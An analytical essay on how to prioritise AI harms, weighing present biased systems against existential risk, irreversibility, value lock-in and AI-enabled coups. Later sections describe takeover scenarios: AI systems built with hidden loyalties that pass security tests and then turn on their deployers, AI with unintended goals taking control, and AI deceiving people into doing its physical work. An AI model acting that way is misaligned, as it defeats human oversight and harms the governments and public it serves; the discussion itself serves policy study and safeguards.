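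American hospitals used a commercial machine-learning system that picked patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the system rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that correcting this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also found that predicting health as well as cost removed 84% of the bias, so even an entrenched pattern can be fairly easy to fix once somebody finds it.

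Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, is suing the software company Workday for discrimination. He says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through its software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, which the company denies. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. At that scale, a fault in one supplier's product could spread widely, and an applicant whom it wrongly marks down may meet the same product at the next employer.

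These cases show clearly that automated decisions have harmed people on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the harm. Strengthening welfare law and appeals might do more to prevent another Robodebt than auditing algorithms would.

### Rights and the claims of individuals

AlgorithmWatch's main philosophical objection to expected value concerns rights. Loi and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis cannot accommodate principles based on dignity and autonomy. On a rights-based view, a benefit to some people cannot simply outweigh a violation of other people's basic rights. Jecker and colleagues add that theories that require maximising the good can justify unethical means to a distant goal.

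The rights argument is strongest for governments and companies that are causing harm themselves, and weaker for donors and researchers. Suppose the government that runs the biased benefits system in Project A proposes to leave it in place and spend the money on Project B, which makes an AI disaster slightly less likely. A defender of rights can reply that the government must stop wronging its citizens, whatever B would achieve. A private foundation that funds B has not wronged the claimants, because it does not run the system. It may still have a duty to help them, but such duties usually leave some choice about whom to help.

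People who would die in a disaster have rights too. Jecker and colleagues also hold that nobody is wronged by never existing. Even if they are right, most of B's 10 million potential victims are alive today.

One difference between the cases is that a researcher can identify the victims in A, while B's potential victims could be anyone. Ten years without the biased system would give each claimant in A about 73 more days of life (0.2 life-years). B lowers the chance of dying for each of 8 billion people by about one in 800,000, which is worth an average of 26 minutes of life. If a funder compares each person's expected gain at the time of the decision, a claimant in A has a claim about 4,000 times as strong as that of a person who might benefit from B. If the funder compares what each victim would actually lose, someone who dies in the disaster loses 40 years, 200 times as much as a claimant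 in A. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right and whether many small claims can add up to outweigh a large one.

Another argument gives priority to the worst off. According to DAIR's *The Real Harms of AI Systems*, refugees and gig workers label data for AI companies on exploitative terms and are also among the first to suffer from automated weapons and surveillance. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point in 2023 when she criticised an open letter that cited her research in calling for a pause in AI development. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

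On many moral theories, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If one counts only people now alive, A is worth 200,000 life-years and B 400,000. A therefore comes out ahead if a year of life for a poor claimant counts for more than twice as much as a year for an average victim of the disaster, a weight some people would accept. But epidemics and wars often kill poor people first, and anyone who dies 40 years early is badly off for that reason alone. Giving priority to the worst off therefore helps the case for A only if B's victims would otherwise have been much better off than A's.

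### Certainty and the low bar

Supporters of work on present harms also argue that the evidence for those harms is much better than the evidence for future catastrophes. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in catastrophe arguments come from expert opinion about unprecedented events. Expected-value theory works best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, and they think using opinions instead creates "false certainty". In a statement with more than 250 signatories, FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argues that researchers already know a good deal about how to design and audit AI systems and resist harmful ones, so policymakers could act on that knowledge now.

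Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that extinction by AI should not be a global priority, though they do not call it impossible. They compare the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They also argue that there would be warning signs, because AI systems depend on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. An AI could not do without humanity until all of that work was automated, and each step towards that point would give people a chance to intervene.

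The philosopher Huw Price makes the best-known case against dismissing the danger. His paper *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answered a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

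For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard, with about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. People who want to set existential risk aside must therefore show that it is extraordinarily unlikely, just as a prosecutor carries the burden of proof in a criminal trial. He answers the objection about opinions by noting that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Decision-makers have to use rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a decision. He also does not think the comparison with Pascal applies, since leading researchers have given estimates far above the tiny probabilities that make such wagers absurd.

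Price's rule is a good reply to people who dismiss a risk outright, but it does much less to settle priorities, because it helps identify which risks to take seriously and not how to divide money among them. The 1% chance of disaster in B is 100,000 times as high as his aviation standard, but a biased benefits system that is certain to do harm also exceeds that standard. The standard is also hard to apply, since it measures risk per flight and nobody has said whether the equivalent for AI is a year, a company or a new model. Price accepts that resources are limited, and recommends that the same community deal with near and distant risks together.

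The argument from certainty also has a weakness, because we can know that a harm exists without knowing whether a project will stop it. If the reform in A had only a one in four chance of working, its expected benefit would be 50,000 life-years instead of 200,000. Nor is being unable to estimate the probability of a catastrophe a reason to treat that probability as close to zero.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thinks the dispute depends largely on whether existential risk is real, and complains that critics rarely explain why the arguments for it fail. Richards and colleagues do explain why, but their warning signs would help only if people noticed them and acted in time. Häggström doubts that an AI would need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into doing the physical work.

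### Whose interests the warnings serve

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for slower AI development because they feared an existential risk. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, as public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction gave them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms.

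Later that month, executives from several leading technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru argued in the same interview that companies want to police themselves to escape liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a comfortable subject for a company because the danger costs it nothing if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if AI escapes control and kills everyone.

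That reasoning leaves out the cost of prevention. A compulsory pause or licensing system could cost a company a great deal even if no disaster came. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the latest round of warnings. Companies also have an interest in playing down the danger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the writers who called extinction by AI a distant prospect, is a vice president at Google.

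Jecker and colleagues use the more careful term "conflict of interest", meaning that a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement. Such a conflict is a good reason to give less weight to executives' claims about their own products and to look for independent evidence, but it can't show that a warning is false. The charge also applies less well to academics who give these warnings, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Whether the warnings draw attention away from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

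### Present harms and structural harms

Writers on this side often defend "present" and "structural" harms together, but most of their arguments support only one of the two. For example, police might arrest a man this year because face-recognition software confused him with someone else. That harm is present, sudden and concentrated on one person. The arguments for giving it priority don't depend on its being structural. The harm is documented, he can demand that the police respect his rights, and he can name the police force and the software supplier. If he is poor, the argument from the worst off also applies to him.

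A gradual concentration of power in a few AI companies during the 2030s would be a structural harm, and Buolamwini lists concentrated power among the most urgent risks. But nobody has measured how much worse it will become, its future victims can't yet show that anyone has wronged them, and estimates of its probability rest on judgement, as estimates of extinction do. Anyone who dismisses catastrophes as speculative has to dismiss the future part of this harm for the same reason.

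The wish to hold someone accountable conflicts with the idea of structural injustice. In 2023 Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". That view supports lawsuits and fines well, and these can work. Facebook deleted a billion face records around the time of a $650 million settlement, Buolamwini told IEEE Spectrum. But Young developed her theory of structural injustice for cases like Sandy's, in which there is nobody to sue.

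Young's account of responsibility extends to structural harms that lie mostly ahead, because it depends on who is helping to build a structure and who has the power to change it, and both groups can be identified before the worst damage occurs. Her account of how structures become harder to change also gives a reason to act early, since changing a system disrupts all the families, firms and governments that have arranged their affairs around it.

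## Irreversibility as the test of priority

Another way to set priorities is to put irreversible harms first, whether they happen in a day or over decades. AI companies already use a version of this idea. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to its April 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A slow harm can therefore meet the last criterion if nobody could remedy it. But it must also be measurable, and many slow harms are hard to measure until they are well advanced.

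One reason for the view is moral. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) points out that an irreversible harm cannot be repaired or compensated for. Another reason is practical. People often learn more about a danger over time, but after an irreversible mistake they cannot use what they learn. Economists have worked out how much the ability to use later knowledge is worth.

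### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to logging. Because logging can be postponed but not undone, preserving the forest for now has an extra value if the authorities expect to learn more about its worth. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, described the same idea as the "irreversibility effect", in which a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their average will make irreversible choices too often.

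Suppose a government could hand a public service over to an AI system. Using the system this year brings a benefit of 10. Next year it is equally likely to prove good, with a benefit of 20, or bad, with a loss of 40.

| Choice | This year | Next year, if good | Next year, if bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to remove the system | 10 | 20 | −40 | 0 |
| Deploy now, and remove the system if it is bad | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
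| Wait, and find out before choosing | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, but find out nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the government still doesn't know next year whether the system is good. Deploying it then would lose 10 on average, so the government never deploys it. Waiting is worth 10 with learning and 0 without it, so the quasi-option value is 10. If the government could remove the system freely, it should deploy now.

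Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule for quasi-option value. If B is next year's uncertain benefit from deploying, the quasi-option value is E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0), where E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the average result of choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the news. The difference is zero if no news will come or if nobody will be free to act on it.

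A cost-benefit study that leaves out the option of waiting can give the wrong answer. If this year's benefit were 15 instead of 10, deploying the irremovable system now would be worth 5. That is better than never deploying it, so the result would favor deployment. But waiting would still be worth 10, and this year's benefit would have to exceed 20 to justify deploying now.

Most real decisions are partly reversible. If the government could remove a bad system at a cost of 6, deploying now would be worth 17. At a removal cost of 20, it would be worth 10, the same as waiting. Above 40, removing the system would cost more than putting up with it, so deploying now would be worth zero, as if removal were impossible.

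The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that the decision rule still uses expected values. The rule therefore doesn't treat an irreversible harm as infinitely bad. An expected-value calculation that includes the option of waiting already accounts for irreversibility in this sense. Using irreversibility as a separate test would change priorities only for someone who thinks that permanence makes a loss worse in itself.

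There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice, and the two results below do not transfer easily to AI. In a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, described in the OECD chapter, uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay.

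### Whether waiting teaches anything

Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, which biologists can study while it stands, but less reasonable for a technology whose harms appear only when people use it.

The economist Joshua Gans's objection to delaying AI depends on whether adoption can be reversed. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. When adoption is reversible, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and it can be worth accepting an expected loss at first in order to learn. When adoption is irreversible, there is still some reason to adopt early, but the risk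 of getting stuck counts against it.

On Gans's assumption, waiting in the example above is worth 0 instead of 10, because the government learns nothing by waiting. If it cannot remove the system, trying it in a tenth of offices doesn't help either. Such a trial would reveal a bad system only one time in ten, so a year without trouble would not justify expansion. The best plan is then to start with three-quarters of offices, which is worth only 1.25. If the government can remove the system, it should deploy everywhere at once, for an expected benefit of 20.

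Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) starts from the opposite assumption, that society learns about the danger as time passes, however many industries have adopted the technology. In their model, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back if a disaster occurs. The best course is therefore to adopt slowly and speed up only after society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If damages are large and grow with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because it also raises the possible damage. Companies tend to adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

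The better assumption depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, so they can learn about that danger before release. Effects on wages, public debate or the treatment of benefit claimants are harder to find until people use the system, which supports Gans's assumption. But his case for speed also depends on adoption being reversible, and people find it harder to give up a system after they have reorganised their work around it.

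A small trial can resolve this dilemma if it reveals enough. If a trial in a tenth of offices were certain to show whether the system was good, it would be worth 9, even if those offices could never remove the system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, likewise treats a pilot as a way to learn without committing fully. It adds, from earlier work on investment, that the possible loss must be limited and the investor must have a real choice about whether to continue.

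The most dangerous AI systems might not meet that condition, because testing a system that could escape its developers' control might itself cause the disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting development before anyone trains such systems, because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. It accepts that a pause has costs and that governments should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths.

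### Sunstein's two meanings of irreversibility

Lawyers and politicians often appeal to irreversibility without defining it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working will never get that afternoon back. Sunstein therefore looks for a narrower meaning that would justify special precautions.

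A harm does not deserve priority just because it is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody needs a special policy to protect wisdom teeth. When people call a harm irreversible, they often just mean that it is very serious and very expensive to repair. In those cases, permanence makes a bad harm worse, and there is no need for a separate principle about irreversible harm.

Sunstein thinks the idea of irreversibility does add something in two cases. In the first, which comes from Arrow and Fisher, it can be worth paying for precautions now to keep a choice open. He bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this case. Under the principle, regulators pay a premium to avoid irreversible harms they do not yet understand, and the size of the premium depends on what they might learn and what the precaution costs. The second case is the loss of something unique that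 money cannot replace, such as a species of tiger. People still make trade-offs about unique things, so this does not mean that society should spend without limit to save them.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defends a separate principle for disasters, which recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, that politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later, and that the probabilities may be unknown. A disaster can meet this test even if society later recovers, while a gradual loss might fail it and still call for precautions because it is irreversible.

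### Four harms compared

Applying the test to AI requires specifying what people would need to restore, who could restore it, and how much effort and money that would take.

| Harm | What people would have to restore | Who could do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Lives, then population and institutions | Nobody can restore the lives; survivors could rebuild the rest | Decades or more of rebuilding |
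| Seizure of power | Elections, courts, and control over the army and police | Citizens, officials and soldiers, perhaps with foreign help | From a few days of resistance to a civil war |
| Biased benefits system | Fair rules, unpaid money, lost health | The government that runs it | Money and staff time; some lost health is beyond repair |
| Loss of human skills | Teachers, training posts and regular practice | Schools, employers and professions | Years of slower or worse work while people learn |

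Mass death is irreversible for everyone who dies, but humanity could recover from the loss of 10 million people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that failure to recover by some chosen date does not prove a loss irreversible, and that anyone claiming it is irreversible needs to explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. Extinction meets that standard because nobody would be left to restore anything. For lesser disasters, whether the loss is irreversible depends on who survives and what they still know how to do.

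The same standard applies to a seizure of power. Portugal's dictatorship began with a military coup in 1926 and ended with another in 1974, when army officers turned against the government. The second coup was possible because the regime needed people to carry its weapons. An AI-assisted seizure would depend on fewer such people, so it could be much harder to reverse than earlier ones. A central question in the argument from lock-in is how likely such a seizure is to become permanent.

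A biased benefits system looks like the most reversible of the four, since a government can change its own rules and repay money. But that takes political will, and it gets harder as the office comes to depend on the software. The Australian government eventually refunded or cancelled the Robodebt debts, but it could not undo the harm to people who had lived with them for years.

It is harder to say whether the loss of human skills can be reversed. If doctors stopped reading scans because AI read them better, a hospital could retrain them while some experienced colleagues were still working. A generation later, there might be nobody left to teach them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools adopt language models, it may be impossible to roll back their use even if they clearly harm learning. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026)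 models a population's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In the model, moderate use of AI can be good for the individual and society, but beyond a threshold the ability collapses. Each user gives less weight to that shared ability than society would, so people use AI more than is best for society. This is a possible mechanism for collapse, but a funder would still need evidence of where the threshold lies and whether people are near it.

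Extinction ranks first under this test, followed by a seizure of power that cannot realistically be reversed. The test does not settle the order of the other two harms. Ten million deaths are permanent for the victims, but society may recover from them. A loss of skills might harm each person only slightly but take generations to repair.

### Where the test can mislead

Whether a harm counts as reversible can depend on whether one is describing its cause or the harm itself. The government in Project A can reform its benefits system after ten years, but by then claimants have lost 200,000 life-years that nobody can return. A funder who gives priority to irreversible harm could therefore rank A low, because the harm is reversible for society, or high, because it is irreversible for some of the claimants.

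The size of a harm matters as well as its permanence. Suppose an AI-related accident kills 100 people who would each have lived another 40 years, for a total loss of 4,000 life-years. A temporary rise in unemployment that takes 0.02 life-years from each of 1 million people causes a loss of 20,000 life-years, five times as much, even if they all later find work. Anyone who always put irreversible harms first would choose to prevent the accident, even though it causes the smaller loss.

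Precautions can also close options. Sunstein describes American lawsuits over logging roads, in which courts had to consider that blocking a road could keep workers from removing diseased trees and let infection spread through national forests. Similarly, if a medical AI system is deployed a year late, patients whose illnesses it would have caught might die. In the worked example, waiting is attractive partly because the same choice will be available next year. If this year's benefit is 15 and the opportunity has a 60% chance of disappearing, waiting is worth only 4, and deploying now is worth 5.

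The people who give something up to keep a choice open may not be the ones who benefit most from it. Sunstein warns that the burden of a precaution can fall on those least able to bear it. A rich country with plenty of doctors may lose little by waiting for better evidence about medical AI, while patients in a country with few doctors may lose a lot.

It is sometimes better to give up options than to keep them open. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Sunstein calls the benefit of such a restriction "precommitment value". A government that expects companies to lobby it to weaken a ban on dangerous AI may want to make the ban hard for its successors to repeal. The ban would also be hard to repeal if it proved mistaken.

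It can also be hard to tell when a slow harm is becoming irreversible. Sunstein discusses an environmental case in which the American judge Stephen Breyer argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just started. Information that arrives late may then change nothing, even though they could still legally stop. The same could happen when a government spends years building its services around an AI system. Each contract and each departure of experienced staff makes going back a little harder, but no single decision makes it impractical.

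## The argument from lock-in

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi accept that the very long-term future matters enormously, but reject Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that people can also cause a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs. They are concerned with changes that could last as long as civilisation does. A dictatorship may not qualify, since it can seem irreversible to everyone who lives under it and still collapse a century later.

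### Two ways to affect the future

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes the action. Kx is the expected value of the future if they take it and no existential catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same two quantities for the baseline. Counting the future after an existential catastrophe as worth zero, the expected benefit of the action is:

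ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term, existential impact, is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the benefit of making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. Under Maxipok, people should consider only existential impact.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without a world government is worth 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

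ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following maxipok would mean forming the world government, although this makes the future worse in expectation. Forming it would be worthwhile if the risk of extinction were above 5%, or if the permanent loss were below 1%, with the other numbers unchanged.

The result also depends on the loss never ending. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, all equally valuable, and the world government fell after 1,000. The loss would then be 0.00005, and forming the government would bring a net benefit of almost 0.01. The loss would have to last 200,000 years to cancel out the lower risk of extinction. No political arrangement has lasted a tenth as long, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to think that future ones could.

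The formula can also be used to compare two of the invented projects. Project B makes extinction less likely by one in 100,000, and Project C makes a seizure of power less likely by one in 1,000. C therefore matches B if a seizure would, on average, reduce the value of humanity's whole future by 1%. A seizure would do so if it had a one in ten chance of becoming permanent and a permanent regime would make the future 10% worse. Thorstad points out that humanity's future may be much shorter than people assume, but this doesn't change the comparison, because a shorter future would reduce the value of both projects in the same proportion.

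### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would still be a good rule if trajectory impact were always small. MacAskill and Assadi think its supporters rely on a premise that the paper calls Dichotomy. According to this premise, nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth close to nothing and one extremely valuable, and no action can produce an outcome outside them. The only way to do a great deal of good would then be to shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy.

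One view is that any reasonably good society will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. On this view, the best possible society draws in those near it, as a planet's gravity pulls in any object that comes near enough. An economic argument supports the same conclusion. As people get richer, extra luxuries matter less to them, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. But some people may have selfish wants that never run out, such as the wish to live for as long as possible. Others might spend their wealth on misguided moral aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that might change their mind.

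Another defence is that value has an upper limit and many futures would come close to it. If 100 billion people lived on a restored Earth, all free, at peace and wonderfully happy, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this world is already close to the limit. But badness does not seem to have a limit. A world of torture ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures could differ greatly, and making one less bad could do a lot of good. A limit on goodness alone could even imply that human extinction would be desirable, because a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale would outweigh the best possible future.

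The last defence is that the best way of using matter and energy may be more than a thousand times as valuable as the average alternative, so a future that misses it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that feelings may vary less than their causes. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this claim.

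They also give two replies that apply to all three defences. The first is that different groups may divide the future's resources. If groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of them and everyone else wastes theirs, the future is worth 30% of the maximum. Raising that share to 31% would improve the future without changing the risk of existential catastrophe. This reply is convincing if a handful of groups share the future, but if there are many thousands, the overall average might be very hard to shift.

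The second reply is that we should be uncertain about Dichotomy. Someone who thinks it may be false has to average a two-cluster distribution with a more spread-out one, and the result usually has no sharp gap in the middle. Dichotomy could still dominate the average if its truth would make the best futures vastly better. MacAskill and Assadi answer that even more extreme theories would then dominate instead, which leads back to the paradoxes about tiny probabilities and enormous values.

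### How an arrangement could become permanent

Past rulers could not control the future indefinitely because they died, their successors wanted different things, and rivals or rebels overthrew their governments. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these obstacles. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

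Suppose the world's dominant government wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AI system that understands the constitution in detail and has the goal of enforcing it, and puts that system in charge of police and military robots. The government stores copies of the system in many places, so no local accident can destroy them all. Copies can also correct one another. If each has an independent 1% chance of developing a certain error, the chance that most copies share it is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.

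The working systems will keep learning, and their values might drift as they do. To guard against this, the government can restart an original copy and ask it to judge any difficult case. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. The government could also build loyal AI systems that far outnumber its opponents, and watch people closely enough to stop them from making powerful weapons or founding a rival state.

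Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, which is a weaker claim than that anyone will build it. They are most confident that one could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could halt economic growth and technological progress to avoid surprises. Their argument is weaker on whether AI systems would keep the intended values. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers want. If an AI's values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experiences might change them. An AI might also follow the words of a constitution while its understanding of "freedom" or "person" shifted as the world changed. If developers never solve these problems, ordinary politics may not continue either, because AI systems with unintended goals could end up in control.

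A second mechanism is the division of space. MacAskill thinks people could begin settling other star systems soon after AGI, since sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The distances between stars could make each system much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill and Assadi add that defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what an attacker wanted. Whoever claimed a system first might then keep it indefinitely. Allocating systems first come, first served would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

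Permanent control could also start as temporary control. A group that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires the risk of losing power to keep shrinking from one period to the next. If a regime had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

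### How a small group could take power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people, or even one, might gain that kind of control. Seizing and holding a country has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Once AI systems can do these people's jobs, a leader may no longer need their cooperation.

They describe three ways this could lead to a coup. Heads of state or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems they sell to others, such as military robots that pass every security test and then turn on the government that deployed them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public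 and break into computers until they were strong enough to take over.

Only the last step of such a coup would be sudden. Earlier steps could include ordinary decisions about whom an AI system should obey, who may inspect it and how many companies supply the army. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards such as rules against using AI to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, wider access to the most capable systems, and government contracts with several suppliers. These institutional changes need to be in place before anyone attempts a coup.

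Keeping power may take less effort than seizing it. MacAskill points out that the rulers of a highly automated society could design most new minds to support the regime, and would have little need to spy on minds that would never rebel. Longer lives would give rulers more reason to hold on to power, but ageing has probably not been the main thing that ends their rule, and replacing disloyal soldiers and officials would do far more to keep them in power. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

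Some people might lock in their values with good intentions. A government that believed in democracy could think it reckless to allow for a future fascist regime, and a fascist government could reason the same way about democracy. Once permanent control seems possible, each has a reason to act before the other. A group that attempted a coup with AI would have to trust the systems carrying it out, which could make it easier for AI with its own goals to take control instead. Preventing coups may therefore also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

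### Historical evidence on persistence

A common objection is that the effects of almost everything people do will eventually fade. Empires fall, borders move, and later generations abandon the values of earlier ones. Extinction seems to be an exception, because nobody remains to reverse it.

The history of states supports the objection. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied methods from research on human ageing to the survival of premodern states. They covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. If the risk only levels off, every state still ends eventually, whereas lock-in escape velocity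 requires the risk to fall towards zero.

A state's laws and beliefs can outlast it, and economists have tried to measure whether they do. In a typical "persistence study", they compare what happened in many places centuries ago with conditions in the same places today. One well-known study linked medieval pogroms in German towns to support for the Nazis. Many of these studies report statistical relationships so strong that they seem hard to explain as chance.

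The economist Morgan Kelly thinks that many of those relationships may only reflect geography. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other, so 250 towns provide much less evidence than 250 unrelated cases. Many conditions also change gradually across a map. Northern Italy differs from southern Italy in dozens of ways, and any two of these will appear to be linked even if they are unrelated. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied three basic checks for such trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

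Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how easily similarities between nearby places can produce false findings. They generated two unrelated variables for 250 imaginary towns, making nearby towns similar, and then tested for a link between the variables without correcting for geography. The test found a statistically significant relationship in 38% of simulations, when a reliable test would do so in about 5%. They then corrected one main result from each of 30 published studies. Most of the original studies had reported odds of about one in 1,000 or less that chance alone would produce so strong a relationship. After the correction, only two results were significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at the weaker 10% level.

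Conley and Kelly stress that historical legacies could still be very large or trivial, and that we cannot tell which from the available data. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. He reviewed seven studies that MacAskill was considering for a book and found "moderate evidence" of long-term causal effects passed from parents to children. Combining the studies that tried to isolate causes, he estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in a historical event changes later outcomes by about 0.11 standard deviations. He warned that later checks might overturn even these results, and that nobody knows whether such effects usually fade, grow or stay the same.

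Some individual laws clearly persist. In American states since 1900, narrowly passing a referendum has made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. A structural harm written into law can therefore outlast the people who chose it, but a century is a tiny fraction of the time that matters in MacAskill and Assadi's calculation.

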